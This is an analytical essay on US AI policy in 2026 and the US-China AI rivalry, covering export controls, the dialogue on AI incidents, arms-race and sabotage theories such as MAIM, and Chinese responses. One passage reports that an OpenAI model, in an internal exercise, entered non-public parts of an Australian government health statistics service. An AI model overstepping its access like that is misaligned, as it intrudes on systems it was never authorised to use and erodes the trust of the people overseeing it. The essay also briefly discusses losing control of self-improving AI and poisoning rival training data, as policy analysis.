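Until 2026, Trump limited foreign access to AI mainly by controlling hardware. That changed after Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model was very good at finding flaws in computer code, which could help hackers as well as defenders. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) recounts that Anthropic and the administration first tried to restrict access to Mythos, but experts soon realised that other companies, including some in China, had similar capabilities or would soon have them. This was a small test of whether America could keep a dangerous capability to itself, and hardly anyone expected the effort to succeed for long.

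On June 2 Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order on cybersecurity and frontier models. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the government would help choose.

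An earlier draft of the executive order asked for 90 days, but the administration dropped it after companies complained, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). A government taking over the industry would be unlikely to back down so easily.

In the final order, Trump wrote that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing system, which leaves agencies free to use powers they have under other laws. Defense One also reported that the order forbids agencies to require licences for AI products, a stronger claim than the text supports.

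A few days later, Trump signed a national security memorandum, which the administration summarised in White House's *Fact Sheet*. It replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum and told the military and intelligence agencies to do several things that a suspicious rival would notice:

- bring in the most advanced models quickly, from several vendors;
- build high-security computing facilities to run future AI systems at scale;
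- make sure that no company can disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the armed forces depend on without prior approval;
- set up a reserve of outside AI experts.

The stated aim was "technological overmatch against every adversary". Overmatch is a military term for being decisively better equipped than the enemy. It is a more threatening aim than market share, and it applies to American armed forces rather than software companies. But an army can have overmatch against an opponent that also has tanks, so the word doesn't imply that only the United States would have AI.

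The rule about disabling systems was probably a response to Anthropic more than to China. In February 2026 Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that only the Pentagon could set such rules, and declared the company a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts. Klare reads the memorandum partly as an attempt to prevent another dispute like that one.

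### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On June 12, ten days after Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on July 1. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) adds that OpenAI initially limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, and argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

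An export rule can have this effect because an online model has customers abroad as soon as it goes on sale. If the company suddenly needs a licence to serve foreigners, it has to identify its foreign users or take the model down. Anthropic had only about 90 minutes' notice, which left little time to check its users' nationalities.

Washington kept two of the world's best models off the market for 19 days. This looked more like an attempt to deny others the decisive capability than any earlier step had, and it hurt allies and paying customers as well as China. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that the administration was still withholding details of how its supposedly voluntary testing system worked.

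The models became available again, though. A state that wanted to keep a capability for itself would have kept them withdrawn, perhaps for everyone but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A temporary withdrawal fits a safety or security review much better than a seizure, even if the review was rushed and badly explained.

A national AGI project would need much more government control than this. The government would have to decide what the companies build, combine their chips and researchers, and keep the resulting model weights. There is no public sign that Washington has done any of this. The leading companies still train rival models with their own money. The June memorandum called for several vendors because the administration thought Biden had let the armed forces become too dependent on one, and that policy is at odds with merging the companies into a single project. Anthropic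 is also fighting the Pentagon in federal court, which would have been unthinkable for a Manhattan Project contractor.

Washington has gained the power to delay or stop a release, along with early knowledge of what the best models can do. Both would help a future national project, because a government can't keep a breakthrough secret if the company that made it can immediately put it online. A rival would have good reason to watch for the next steps, such as an order to share compute or a model that the government never allows back on the market.

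### The dialogue with China

The two governments also started talking about AI while they were tightening and loosening these controls. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) cites a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, who said Trump and Xi agreed on government talks when Trump visited China in May 2026. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) reports that Bessent discussed AI with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20, which China's commerce ministry called the first AI dialogue. The discussion took place within the regular trade negotiations.

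At that meeting Bessent proposed that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the talks left out chip export controls. From Beijing's perspective, the US was willing to discuss the dangers of AI but not these controls, its main method of holding back Chinese AI.

During Xi's state visit to Washington later that week, the presidents approved a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for AI incidents. Both governments announced the measures. In a fact sheet cited in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House promised the next meeting by November, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) also gave November as the date.

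The two sides didn't agree on the name. The White House said both had chosen "super intelligence" and called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". China's foreign ministry kept calling it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The new term has already caused confusion at least once. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Bessent on "SI" and added "superintelligence" in brackets, so its readers would think that Washington and Beijing were negotiating over something far beyond today's AI.

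The incident channel could be useful, but much about it was still undecided in mid-November. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing public on who would staff it, which incidents would count or what either side should do after a warning. Christopher LaRoche warned in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

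OpenAI has disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, Beijing might well have suspected American spies. A prompt explanation through the channel could have eased tensions, but only if OpenAI had told Washington in time and Beijing had believed the explanation.

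It is unconfirmed whether the separate November session took place, and neither government had announced a date by November 17. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later, and Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved.

Bessent says there was a result, though it came from the leaders' meeting. The result goes further than Biden and Xi's agreement in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is also hard to verify, because nobody outside a command centre can see whether an officer made a decision or just approved a machine's suggestion.

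The United States has a better record on offers to rivals than its 2025 documents suggest. At least on paper, it and China have both promised to keep humans involved and must warn each other. But these commitments cover only how states use AI and what they do when it goes wrong. They would not stop the United States from building AGI first or keeping it to itself. Bessent said in the same interview that competition would continue and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

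Bessent wanted the dialogue to discuss checks on advanced AI systems before their release. If both countries eventually accepted such checks, each would have a limit on its own most capable models. China's public summary of the planned talks did not include the checks. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

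## Why a rival might treat a national AI project as a threat

A state can alarm its rivals without meaning to. Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, explained why in a 1978 article on the "security dilemma". Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe, so they arm in response, and then the first state feels less safe too, even if none of them is aggressive. Washington might pay for an enormous data centre because it fears a Chinese breakthrough, but Beijing couldn't be sure of that motive and could see the data centre as a threat.

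Jervis thought the security dilemma was worst when attackers had the advantage and nobody could tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. A line of forts doesn't worry neighbours much because it can't be used to invade them. AI is nearly the opposite. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control in their essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Civilian and military AI often work identically, and inspectors would have to pry into a state's military and economic secrets to tell them apart.

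### What talk and conduct should do to a rival's beliefs

A rival therefore has to infer American intentions from what it can see. Political scientists distinguish cheap talk, which carries no penalty and which a state might offer whatever its intentions, from costly signals, which a state with different intentions would be reluctant to imitate. In the 1990s, James Fearon of Stanford University described two kinds of costly signal. A state can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as moving troops to a border, or it can tie its hands by making a commitment it would suffer for breaking, such as a public pledge that voters care about.

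To use invented numbers, suppose 100 American governments look the same from Beijing, and 20 want a strategic monopoly while 80 are ordinary competitors. Before hearing any talk of dominance, Beijing would put the chance of a monopoly bid at 20 percent. Eighteen of the 20 monopoly-seekers talk about dominance, but so do 64 of the 80 competitors, because voters and companies like to hear it. Of the 82 governments that talk this way, 18 want a monopoly, so hearing such talk raises Beijing's estimate only to 22 percent.

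Suppose the rival now discovers a secret crash programme to build superintelligence. Sixteen of the monopoly-seekers would run one, but only eight of the competitors would, so the rival's belief that it faces a monopoly-seeker should rise to 16 out of 24, or 67 percent. The programme is evidence because it is expensive and few ordinary competitors would want one, though it isn't strictly a signal, since the government is trying to hide it.

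| What the rival sees | Chance if the US seeks a monopoly | Chance if it is an ordinary competitor | Rival's belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk of dominance | 90 percent | 80 percent | 22 percent |
| An open crash programme | 80 percent | 40 percent | 33 percent |
| A secret crash programme | 80 percent | 10 percent | 67 percent |
| Sales of good chips to the rival | 20 percent | 60 percent | 8 percent |

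The security dilemma makes the open programme weaker evidence of a bid for monopoly, because a competitor that only feared falling behind might well start one too. Chip sales to China are reassuring as long as a country seeking monopoly would rarely make them. If Sriram Krishnan is right that these sales hold back Chinese chipmakers, a clever country seeking monopoly would also make them, so they should reassure Beijing less.

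A rival's conclusion depends heavily on its initial belief. A rival that began at 5 percent would reach only 30 percent after finding the secret programme, while one that began at 50 percent would reach 89 percent. A careless analyst can also give speeches too much weight. Counting ten statements about dominance as separate evidence would raise the belief from 20 to 45 percent. But officials copy phrases from one another, as the White House did with the epigraph to its Action Plan, so ten statements may provide little more evidence than one.

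### The case that rivals would sabotage a monopoly bid

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a serious American bid for AI monopoly would provoke an attack. They suppose that a government or company runs 10,000 copies of an AI that does AI research 100 times as fast as a human. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think this process, which they call an intelligence recursion, could give one state a lead that nobody else could close.

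A US project to build superintelligence would endanger a rival whether or not it went well. If the Americans kept control of the system, they could dictate terms to everyone else, and if they lost control, the rival might not survive. American promises to be careful would not help much, because a careful project that succeeded would still give the United States a monopoly.

States have considered preventive attacks over lesser threats. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack before it got the bomb, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the 1960s. Neither attack took place, so these cases show that preventive attacks can be tempting, but not that governments usually carry them out.

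A rival could begin an attack on an AI project by spying on it, then have insiders tamper with its training data or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model was mediocre. If that failed, the rival could launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants. The next step would be missile strikes, or threats against targets unrelated to AI. Burying the data centres would protect them from some of these attacks, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long, and the builders could still unknowingly hire a saboteur.

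*Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that sabotaging an AI project is so much easier than defending one that states already live under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), whether or not any government has adopted it as a policy. The name recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Under MAIM, each side threatens to strike a rival's project that has not yet hurt anyone, so a great deal depends on when a state decides that the project has gone too far.

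*Superintelligence Strategy* uses the commission's 2024 proposal as its main example of what not to do. It describes the proposal as a plan to send AI chips to a compound in the American desert and build superintelligence there to gain a strategic monopoly. The commission asked for neither a desert compound nor a monopoly. But the paper was written by three Americans, including a former head of Google. If they took the recommendation as a bid for monopoly, a Chinese reader could reasonably do the same.

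They also describe how such a project might end, depending on whether China sabotages it, whether it outpaces China, whether the Americans keep control of the recursion, and whether the project actually produces superintelligence or a superweapon. They expect the typical outcome to be extreme escalation and the worst to be the death of everyone.

In one of these paths, the project gets ahead of China without being sabotaged, and the Americans stay in control but don't achieve superintelligence. The balance of power barely changes, but Beijing still condemns the attempt at strategic monopoly as a severe escalation. This case matters because the United States suffers the diplomatic consequences of a monopoly bid without getting the monopoly. It is also quite plausible, since nobody knows whether an intelligence recursion would lead to superintelligence.

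*The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in Time, says that Washington might threaten to sabotage a Chinese project, and that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin could do the same to an American one. It gives Putin little chance of getting the technology first. By this logic, Russia might be more inclined than China to interfere, because a country that is unlikely to win has nothing to gain from letting the race continue.

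### The Manhattan Trap

A few weeks after the commission reported, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap* by working out what would follow if the assumptions behind the case for racing were true. They don't try to show that those assumptions are true.

Anyone who wants the United States to race for superintelligence has to assume that the first state to build it will gain a decisive military advantage. That state would need a sudden leap in capability, because others could keep up with gradual improvement, and a way around nuclear deterrence. Supporters of a race must also assume that governments understand this and act rationally to survive, because otherwise there would be no racing rival to fear.

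But a China that understood this would see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might risk a limited war to stop it. Katzke and Futerman find three ways in which the United States could race without a significant risk of war:

- China hasn't realised what superintelligence would mean, in which case there was no reason to race.
- The United States keeps the project secret, which is unlikely given the energy, chips and people it would need.
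- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means that the race is close and nobody has time to spare for safety.

Chinese theft of the research would erase the American lead, but preventing that theft would give China more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman add two dangers that would remain even without a war. A leap in AI sudden enough to overwhelm every other military would leave very little time to work out how to control the system. They also think American democracy might not survive, because whoever controlled the system, perhaps one company or part of one agency, would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans that the United States had over China.

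They therefore see the rivalry as a trust dilemma, a game in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does. They reject the common view that it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does. In their illustration, both states get 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

With those payoffs, a side needs very little trust in the other to justify holding back. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so an inspection system could miss a good deal of cheating and still make restraint sensible.

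The weak point is the payoff of 2 for racing alone, which Katzke and Futerman chose to express how dangerous they think even a solitary race would be. If a government valued racing alone at 9, it would need better than even odds that its rival was holding back before holding back itself. Above 10, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the government would race even if it trusted its rival to hold back. A government that wants a strategic monopoly and thinks it can control the result would put the value above 10. So when a rival judges how likely a monopoly bid is, as in the worked example, it is also judging whether it is in a prisoner's dilemma.

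The paper itself includes a case in which racing looks rational. In it, the United States sees a 10 percent risk of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as extinction, it will build its own. The paper argues that both governments would still prefer that neither country build one. That is true of governments that only want to survive, as the paper assumes, but less obviously true of one that wants to dominate.

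RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models a single round of the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation would produce the most economic growth, but in the model's equilibrium each side sabotages the other. Adding sudden "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the outcome worse. In December 2025 RAND described another of its studies as finding only that a prisoner's dilemma "could" arise, depending on how the two governments weigh the risks against the advantage of being first. The mathematics can't settle whether the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, because that depends on the payoffs the modellers assume.

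Verification is the other disputed point. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, because it would need the very largest data centres. They concede that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or found much more efficient methods. Another difficulty is that the American companies that might build superintelligence also sell AI to hundreds of millions of customers, and the data centres for both look the same from a satellite.

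### Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

All of these arguments depend on AI being able to counter nuclear weapons. If China can still destroy American cities, an American superintelligence is alarming but doesn't make China helpless. Fearon doubts that superintelligence would ever do so, and his essay in the collection by Kreps and colleagues is the most thorough challenge to the idea of a strategic monopoly.

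He argues that disarming a nuclear power means destroying every submarine, mobile launcher, bomber and hidden warhead at nearly the same moment. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so the attacker could not reliably estimate the odds of success, however clever its AI. The defender could make the problem harder by using decoys or choosing routes at random.

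Many of the defender's options need no advanced AI. If AI made submarines easy to find in the open ocean, China could put missile submarines in Lake Qinghai, out of reach of the ships that hunt them. If AI made missile defence perfect, a desperate government could smuggle small nuclear bombs into American cities along drug traffickers' routes. Fearon mentions North Korea, which has about 7 percent of America's population and a tiny economy but is safe from invasion because of its nuclear weapons.

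If he is right, Beijing has much less reason to attack an American project, and Washington has much less reason to start one. The history of missile defence supports him up to a point. Fearon says that Russian worries about American defences appear to have contributed to the development of weapons that avoid them, including Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo. Developing such weapons is expensive and can be dangerous, but it is a much milder response than sabotage, and Russia did not bomb the interceptors.

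This may not reassure a rival, though. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another of the essays, thinks leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than what it can do. A Chinese leader who thought his missiles would be useless within a year might attack even if his engineers could have shown within two years that he was wrong.

### Whether a rival would see the project, and attack it

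Hendrycks and colleagues released their paper on March 5, 2025. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, on March 13. Much of the debate since has been about whether sabotage threats could work in practice.

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that a state can't deter a project it can't observe, and that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents admit. Governments can count data centres, but DeepSeek's R1 showed that the number of chips may not reveal how capable the models are.

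Poor intelligence also changes the worked example. Suppose the rival's spies report a secret crash programme 70 percent of the time when one exists and 20 percent of the time when none does. A report of one should then raise the rival's belief in a monopoly bid from 20 percent to about 38 percent, rather than to 67 percent.

Whether a 38 percent chance of a monopoly bid justifies sabotage depends on how likely the sabotage is to work and how much it would hurt the rival. Suppose the rival rates the harm of living under an American monopoly at 100 points and the harm from retaliation and lost trade at 30, and that sabotage would work 60 percent of the time. It should then attack only if it thinks a monopoly bid is more likely than not, so it would attack at 67 percent and wait at 38. A real government would not do sums like this, but it would still have to judge how far to trust its spies,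 whether its hackers would succeed and how America would respond.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that a standoff might hold for now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, which rivals can find and damage. They doubt it would last, because security at AI companies would have to keep out terrorists while staying weak enough for Chinese intelligence to get in. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier AI, and they rate the risk of war as high both for such a standoff and for an American national project.

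China might also know about the project and leave it alone. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, steal what it could and then put the technology to better use. An attack would only interrupt the research China was copying. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. If so, a state-run project would be more provocative than a private one, even with the same chips and researchers.

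*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, another RAND paper, by Burdette and Demelash, examines what would make leaders more or less likely to attack. The newsletter Import AI summed up its answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". So the more American officials say that AI will decide who rules the world, the more reason they give a rival to take an American lead seriously. Their speeches could persuade Beijing that a monopoly would be worth having, even if they do little to show that Washington wants one.

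Critics disagree about what threats of sabotage would do. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that they never reach a stable equilibrium and so invite miscalculation. RAND's prisoner's dilemma does have a stable equilibrium, but it is mutual sabotage, which is hardly better. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that superpowers will be tempted to sabotage each other with or without MAIM, and that the right measures could turn this temptation into deterrence. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks MAIM created the danger, but it doesn't help much with knowing when a rival has crossed the line.

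The RAND critics would rather remove the motive for an attack. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to withstand whatever happens, without trying to win the race or slow it. A rival should find a country that follows this advice less frightening than one with a crash programme, but nobody can be sure, because a state preparing a bid for monopoly would also harden its data centres against attack.

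### What players have done in war games

There is little direct evidence about how people judge a rival's AI project. Most of it comes from games, whose designers choose how powerful the AI is and how much the players know about it. None of the games below is a survey of the officials or publics whose reactions matter.

The best-known game is Intelligence Rising, in which teams play governments such as the United States and China and the leading technology companies. Its developers drew their conclusions from the impressions of facilitators who had run 43 games over four years. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. Katzke and Futerman cite the same game as "regularly" producing such conflicts. This difference matters a lot here, and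 facilitators' impressions aren't enough to show which word is accurate. People who know they are playing a two-day game may also be quicker to use missiles than a real government that could lose cities.

In 2023, the think tank CSIS ran crisis games for *Algorithmic Stability* in which experienced players had differing amounts of information about a rival's AI. This design is useful because it can separate the effect of the technology from the effect of not knowing about it. But the games dealt with military AI during a crisis, not a national project to build AGI.

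RAND's exercises come closest to the question, though they examine how the United States might respond to a Chinese project. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario in which the players advise the American president. Intelligence agencies tell them that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Later, a leading American company says it has already crossed the threshold and asks for the government's help. In reality, Amazon alone planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026, so the players were reacting to who was spending the money, and why, as much as to the amount.

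Girven, who also works on the RAND exercises, counts 52 two-hour runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, which works out to about 13 players per run. If the runs were split evenly among the scenarios, roughly 80 people would have played the China scenario. RAND's summary describes their reasoning but does not give the number who recommended each option.

The scenario told the players that the Chinese programme existed, but they still had trouble deciding whether to believe the technical claims. Although they were all considering the same Chinese project, those who thought AGI would give the first country a lasting advantage wanted a faster, more aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. Predd and colleagues also found that players'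 views of the first-mover advantage influenced how seriously they considered steps that could help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous.

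## How Chinese and Russian officials and analysts read the American moves

Over the past two years, Chinese officials have said little in public about the American documents but a great deal about export controls. Chinese scholars have read the documents more closely and disagree about whether Washington has a plan for AGI, a science programme or mostly a slogan.

These sources deserve different weights. Xi Jinping and the ministries speak for the Chinese government, and they repeat approved phrases so faithfully that a new one is usually significant. But they also want to win over other governments. DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's July 2026 speech in Shanghai described the conference where he gave it as a crucial venue for Beijing to "pitch an alternate model for global AI development". Officials who tell Indonesia or Kazakhstan that a few countries are hoarding AI could win support by saying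 so, whether or not they believe it.

State-owned newspapers show which interpretation the Communist Party is happy for readers to have. Scholars have more freedom, and some advise the government. Those who write in Chinese and end with advice to Chinese ministries are probably not trying to influence foreign readers, though a researcher who wants more money for Chinese AI has a reason to exaggerate the American threat. None of these sources shows what Xi's advisers tell him in private.

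### What officials said about each document

On July 24, 2025, the day after the Action Plan came out, a reporter from the news agency AFP told Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun that the plan aimed "to cement U.S. dominance in AI" and asked for a comment. Guo did not use the word "dominance" in his two-sentence reply. He called for open and inclusive development of AI and said the emphasis should be on sharing its benefits, not on "confrontation and competition", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on July 24, 2025* (2025).

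There is even less on the other two documents, the commission's report and the Genesis order. On November 20, 2024, the day after the commission called for an AGI programme, reporters asked another spokesman, Lin Jian, about Pakistan, Taiwan and the trial of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, but the Chinese Foreign Ministry's transcript has no question about the commission. The ministry's transcripts for November 25 and 26, 2025, the two days after Trump signed the Genesis order, are mostly about a quarrel with Japan over Taiwan and do not mention Genesis.

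This silence is weak evidence, because spokespeople mainly answer what reporters ask, the ministry sometimes leaves exchanges out of its transcripts, and three afternoons are a small sample. Still, a government that thought it had just learned of a plan to make it helpless would probably have raised the subject without being asked.

The ministry had been much blunter two months before Guo's answer on the Action Plan. In May 2025, Trump announced $25 billion in initial funding for Golden Dome, a missile shield. Spokeswoman Mao Ning said it "undermines global strategic balance and stability" and that the United States was "obsessed with seeking its own absolute security", according to RTHK's *China slams Trump's 'Golden Dome' missile plan* (2025). Beijing uses such language when it thinks an American project might weaken its nuclear deterrent, as a strategic monopoly in AI would.

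The difference may have other causes. Golden Dome had a budget and an obvious military purpose, while the Action Plan was a list of recommendations. A government might also keep quiet about a threat it was secretly preparing to sabotage. But Molotov publicly attacked the American atomic monopoly at the General Assembly in 1946, while Soviet scientists were working on a bomb.

Beijing reacted even more mildly to the new name. When reporters asked on September 26, 2026 about the White House's use of "super intelligence" in its summary of Xi's state visit, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said China respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The Chinese version, which the Hong Kong China News Agency (香港中通社) carried, is 尊重美方的提法. A 提法 is a way of putting something, so the ministry was treating the name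 as a matter of wording. This suggests that it did not take the name as the announcement of a project to build superintelligence, although it also had reason to be polite because the visit had only just ended.

State media paid more attention to the commission, but not to AGI in particular. China Daily (2024) mentioned the "Manhattan Project-like" programme alongside a proposal to end China's permanent normal trade relations, the status that gives Chinese goods ordinary American tariff rates. The experts it consulted thought the commission's report made Washington look weak and defensive. When the commission published its next report, Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University told Global Times (2025) that it was "a highly politicized document based on pre-set conclusions". Both newspapers attacked the commission's hostility to China and said very little about what AGI might do.

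### Li Qiang's warning about monopoly

Chinese leaders use the word "monopoly". On July 26, 2025, three days after the Action Plan was released, Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that a few countries and companies held the key resources and capabilities. He warned that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would make AI "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises", TechCentral reported.

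Li's warning was not necessarily a reply to the White House, despite its timing. The conference is held every year, and Li named no country, as Bloomberg Tax's *China Premier Warns of AI ‘Monopoly’ as US Effort Quickens* (2025) pointed out. China had already objected to "technological monopolies" that create barriers and disrupt the AI supply chain in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, more than a year before the commission asked for an AGI programme.

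Li seems to have meant something closer to an economic monopoly than a strategic one. He used the word alongside controls and restrictions, and in the same speech he acknowledged that a shortage of chips was a major bottleneck. He was also worried about companies, which can monopolise a market but can't easily force China to surrender. He proposed a world AI organisation through which countries would share knowledge and talent, which would do little to protect China from a United States that had superintelligence.

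China's diplomats have taken the same message even to the OPCW, the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. In *中国代表团在禁化武组织第110届执理会议题9“新兴技术”下所作发言*, a 2025 statement, the Chinese delegation said the world must not let a few countries monopolise (垄断) the "development and governance" of AI, and cited a proverb that one flower on its own does not make a spring. The word "governance" matters because a country can monopolise the writing of rules without being the only one to own the technology. The complaint could easily be aimed at Washington's export programme.

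### Sharper words for export controls

Beijing complains most about what Washington does to Chinese companies. On November 28, 2024, nine days after the commission's report, a reporter asked China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) about American plans to restrict as many as 200 more Chinese chip companies. Spokesman He Yadong replied that China "firmly opposes" stretching the idea of national security and "abusing export control measures" (MOFCOM, 2024).

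This has been the pattern ever since:

- In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance warned an audience in Paris against working with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. Guo replied that China opposed "drawing lines based on ideology", the news site Nukta reported.
- In April 2026 Guo urged Washington to stop its "technological coercion", according to Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026), after American officials accused China over the intellectual property of AI laboratories.
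- In July 2026 Xi himself chided the United States for its curbs on sharing technology, PBS reported.
- In September 2026 Mao Ning dismissed an American intelligence advisory about "distillation", the practice of training one model on the answers of another. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* summarises her reply. MOFCOM has also objected to American plans for sanctions over the same practice, accusing Washington of "politicizing and instrumentalising" trade and technology.

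So Chinese officials object far more to controls and accusations than to talk of dominance or to Genesis. One reason is that controls already cost Chinese companies money, while an American AGI is still hypothetical. Another is that protest might persuade Washington to loosen its chip rules, which it has done before, but will not persuade an American president to stop promising to win.

Denying a technology to others is one of the four conditions for a monopoly bid, so a government that feared such a bid would also protest against export controls, but it would probably give that fear as a reason. Chinese officials say the controls are discriminatory, ideological and bad for trade. They don't argue that the controls are part of a plan that also includes building an American AGI.

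Some Chinese commentators give more weight to the controls than to the three documents, which they see as late additions to the same policy. Guancha's *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026) is an interview with Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American technology policy at Fudan University in Shanghai. The site's introduction dates "the campaign to hem in China's high-technology industries" to Trump's first term and treats his decision to put Huawei on the Entity List, which stops most American companies from supplying it without a licence, as the campaign's symbol. On this account, Washington has been trying to contain China for almost a decade, for reasons that did not originally depend on a theory of superintelligence.

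### Mei Yang's case for a national project

On October 15, 2026, about two weeks after Trump's renaming order, the Chinese outlet Greater Bay Area Review (大湾区评论) published Mei Yang's *从“人工智能”到“超级智能”* ("From 'artificial intelligence' to 'super intelligence'"). Its subtitle says that the United States is turning AI into a project of national strategic competition.

Mei's article points out that today's models are still some way from superintelligence and that the order keeps the old legal definition for now. A careful Chinese reader could evidently understand the name despite the translation problem. Mei is interested in why a president would add the name of a technology that does not exist to the government's official vocabulary.

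For decades companies competed to build better software while the government paid for basic research and stayed in the background. But frontier AI now depends on chips, electricity, factories, military buyers and international rules, and no company controls all of these. Mei concludes that AI has become a question of national capability, and that the new name signals to Americans and foreigners that Washington will organise the competition on that basis.

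Mei then argues that the name helps in the United States. Many Americans worry about their jobs and privacy, or about data centres that use a lot of land, water and power. If they see AI mainly as a danger, they will demand regulation. A grander name makes AI sound like an opportunity. This part of the argument is persuasive and fits Trump's own reasons for the change.

Mei's related claim that the order builds a "firewall" (防火墙) between two policies is much weaker. Mei thinks the order treats today's "artificial intelligence" as an industry to speed up and tomorrow's "super intelligence" as a danger to govern later. But the order merged the two categories, and a firewall would have required Trump to keep both names.

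The companies went along quickly. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, began calling data centres "Super Intelligence Factories". Mei attributes this to converging interests, since companies that join a national strategy can expect more resources and lighter regulation, while the government gets an industry that shares its goals. Mei calls the relationship symbiotic and does not say that the state has taken over the companies.

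Mei's last piece of evidence is the interagency body led by the director of national intelligence. Mei compares it to the "leading groups" that the Chinese Communist Party uses to push several ministries towards one goal, so in this account Washington is becoming a little more like Beijing. The article's Chinese name for the body is 超级智能部队, and 部队 ordinarily means troops or a military unit, so someone who saw only a headline might picture soldiers. Mei correctly describes the body as a group of officials from intelligence, trade, defence research and government administration who report to the president.

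The outlet's editors summarize the relationship's future as "发展拒止、风险防止", which means roughly that each side denies the other development while both prevent risks. They expect competition and cooperation to continue together, with the advantage going to whichever country first turns AI into strategic capability. In the race they describe, one country can lead while the other still has AI.

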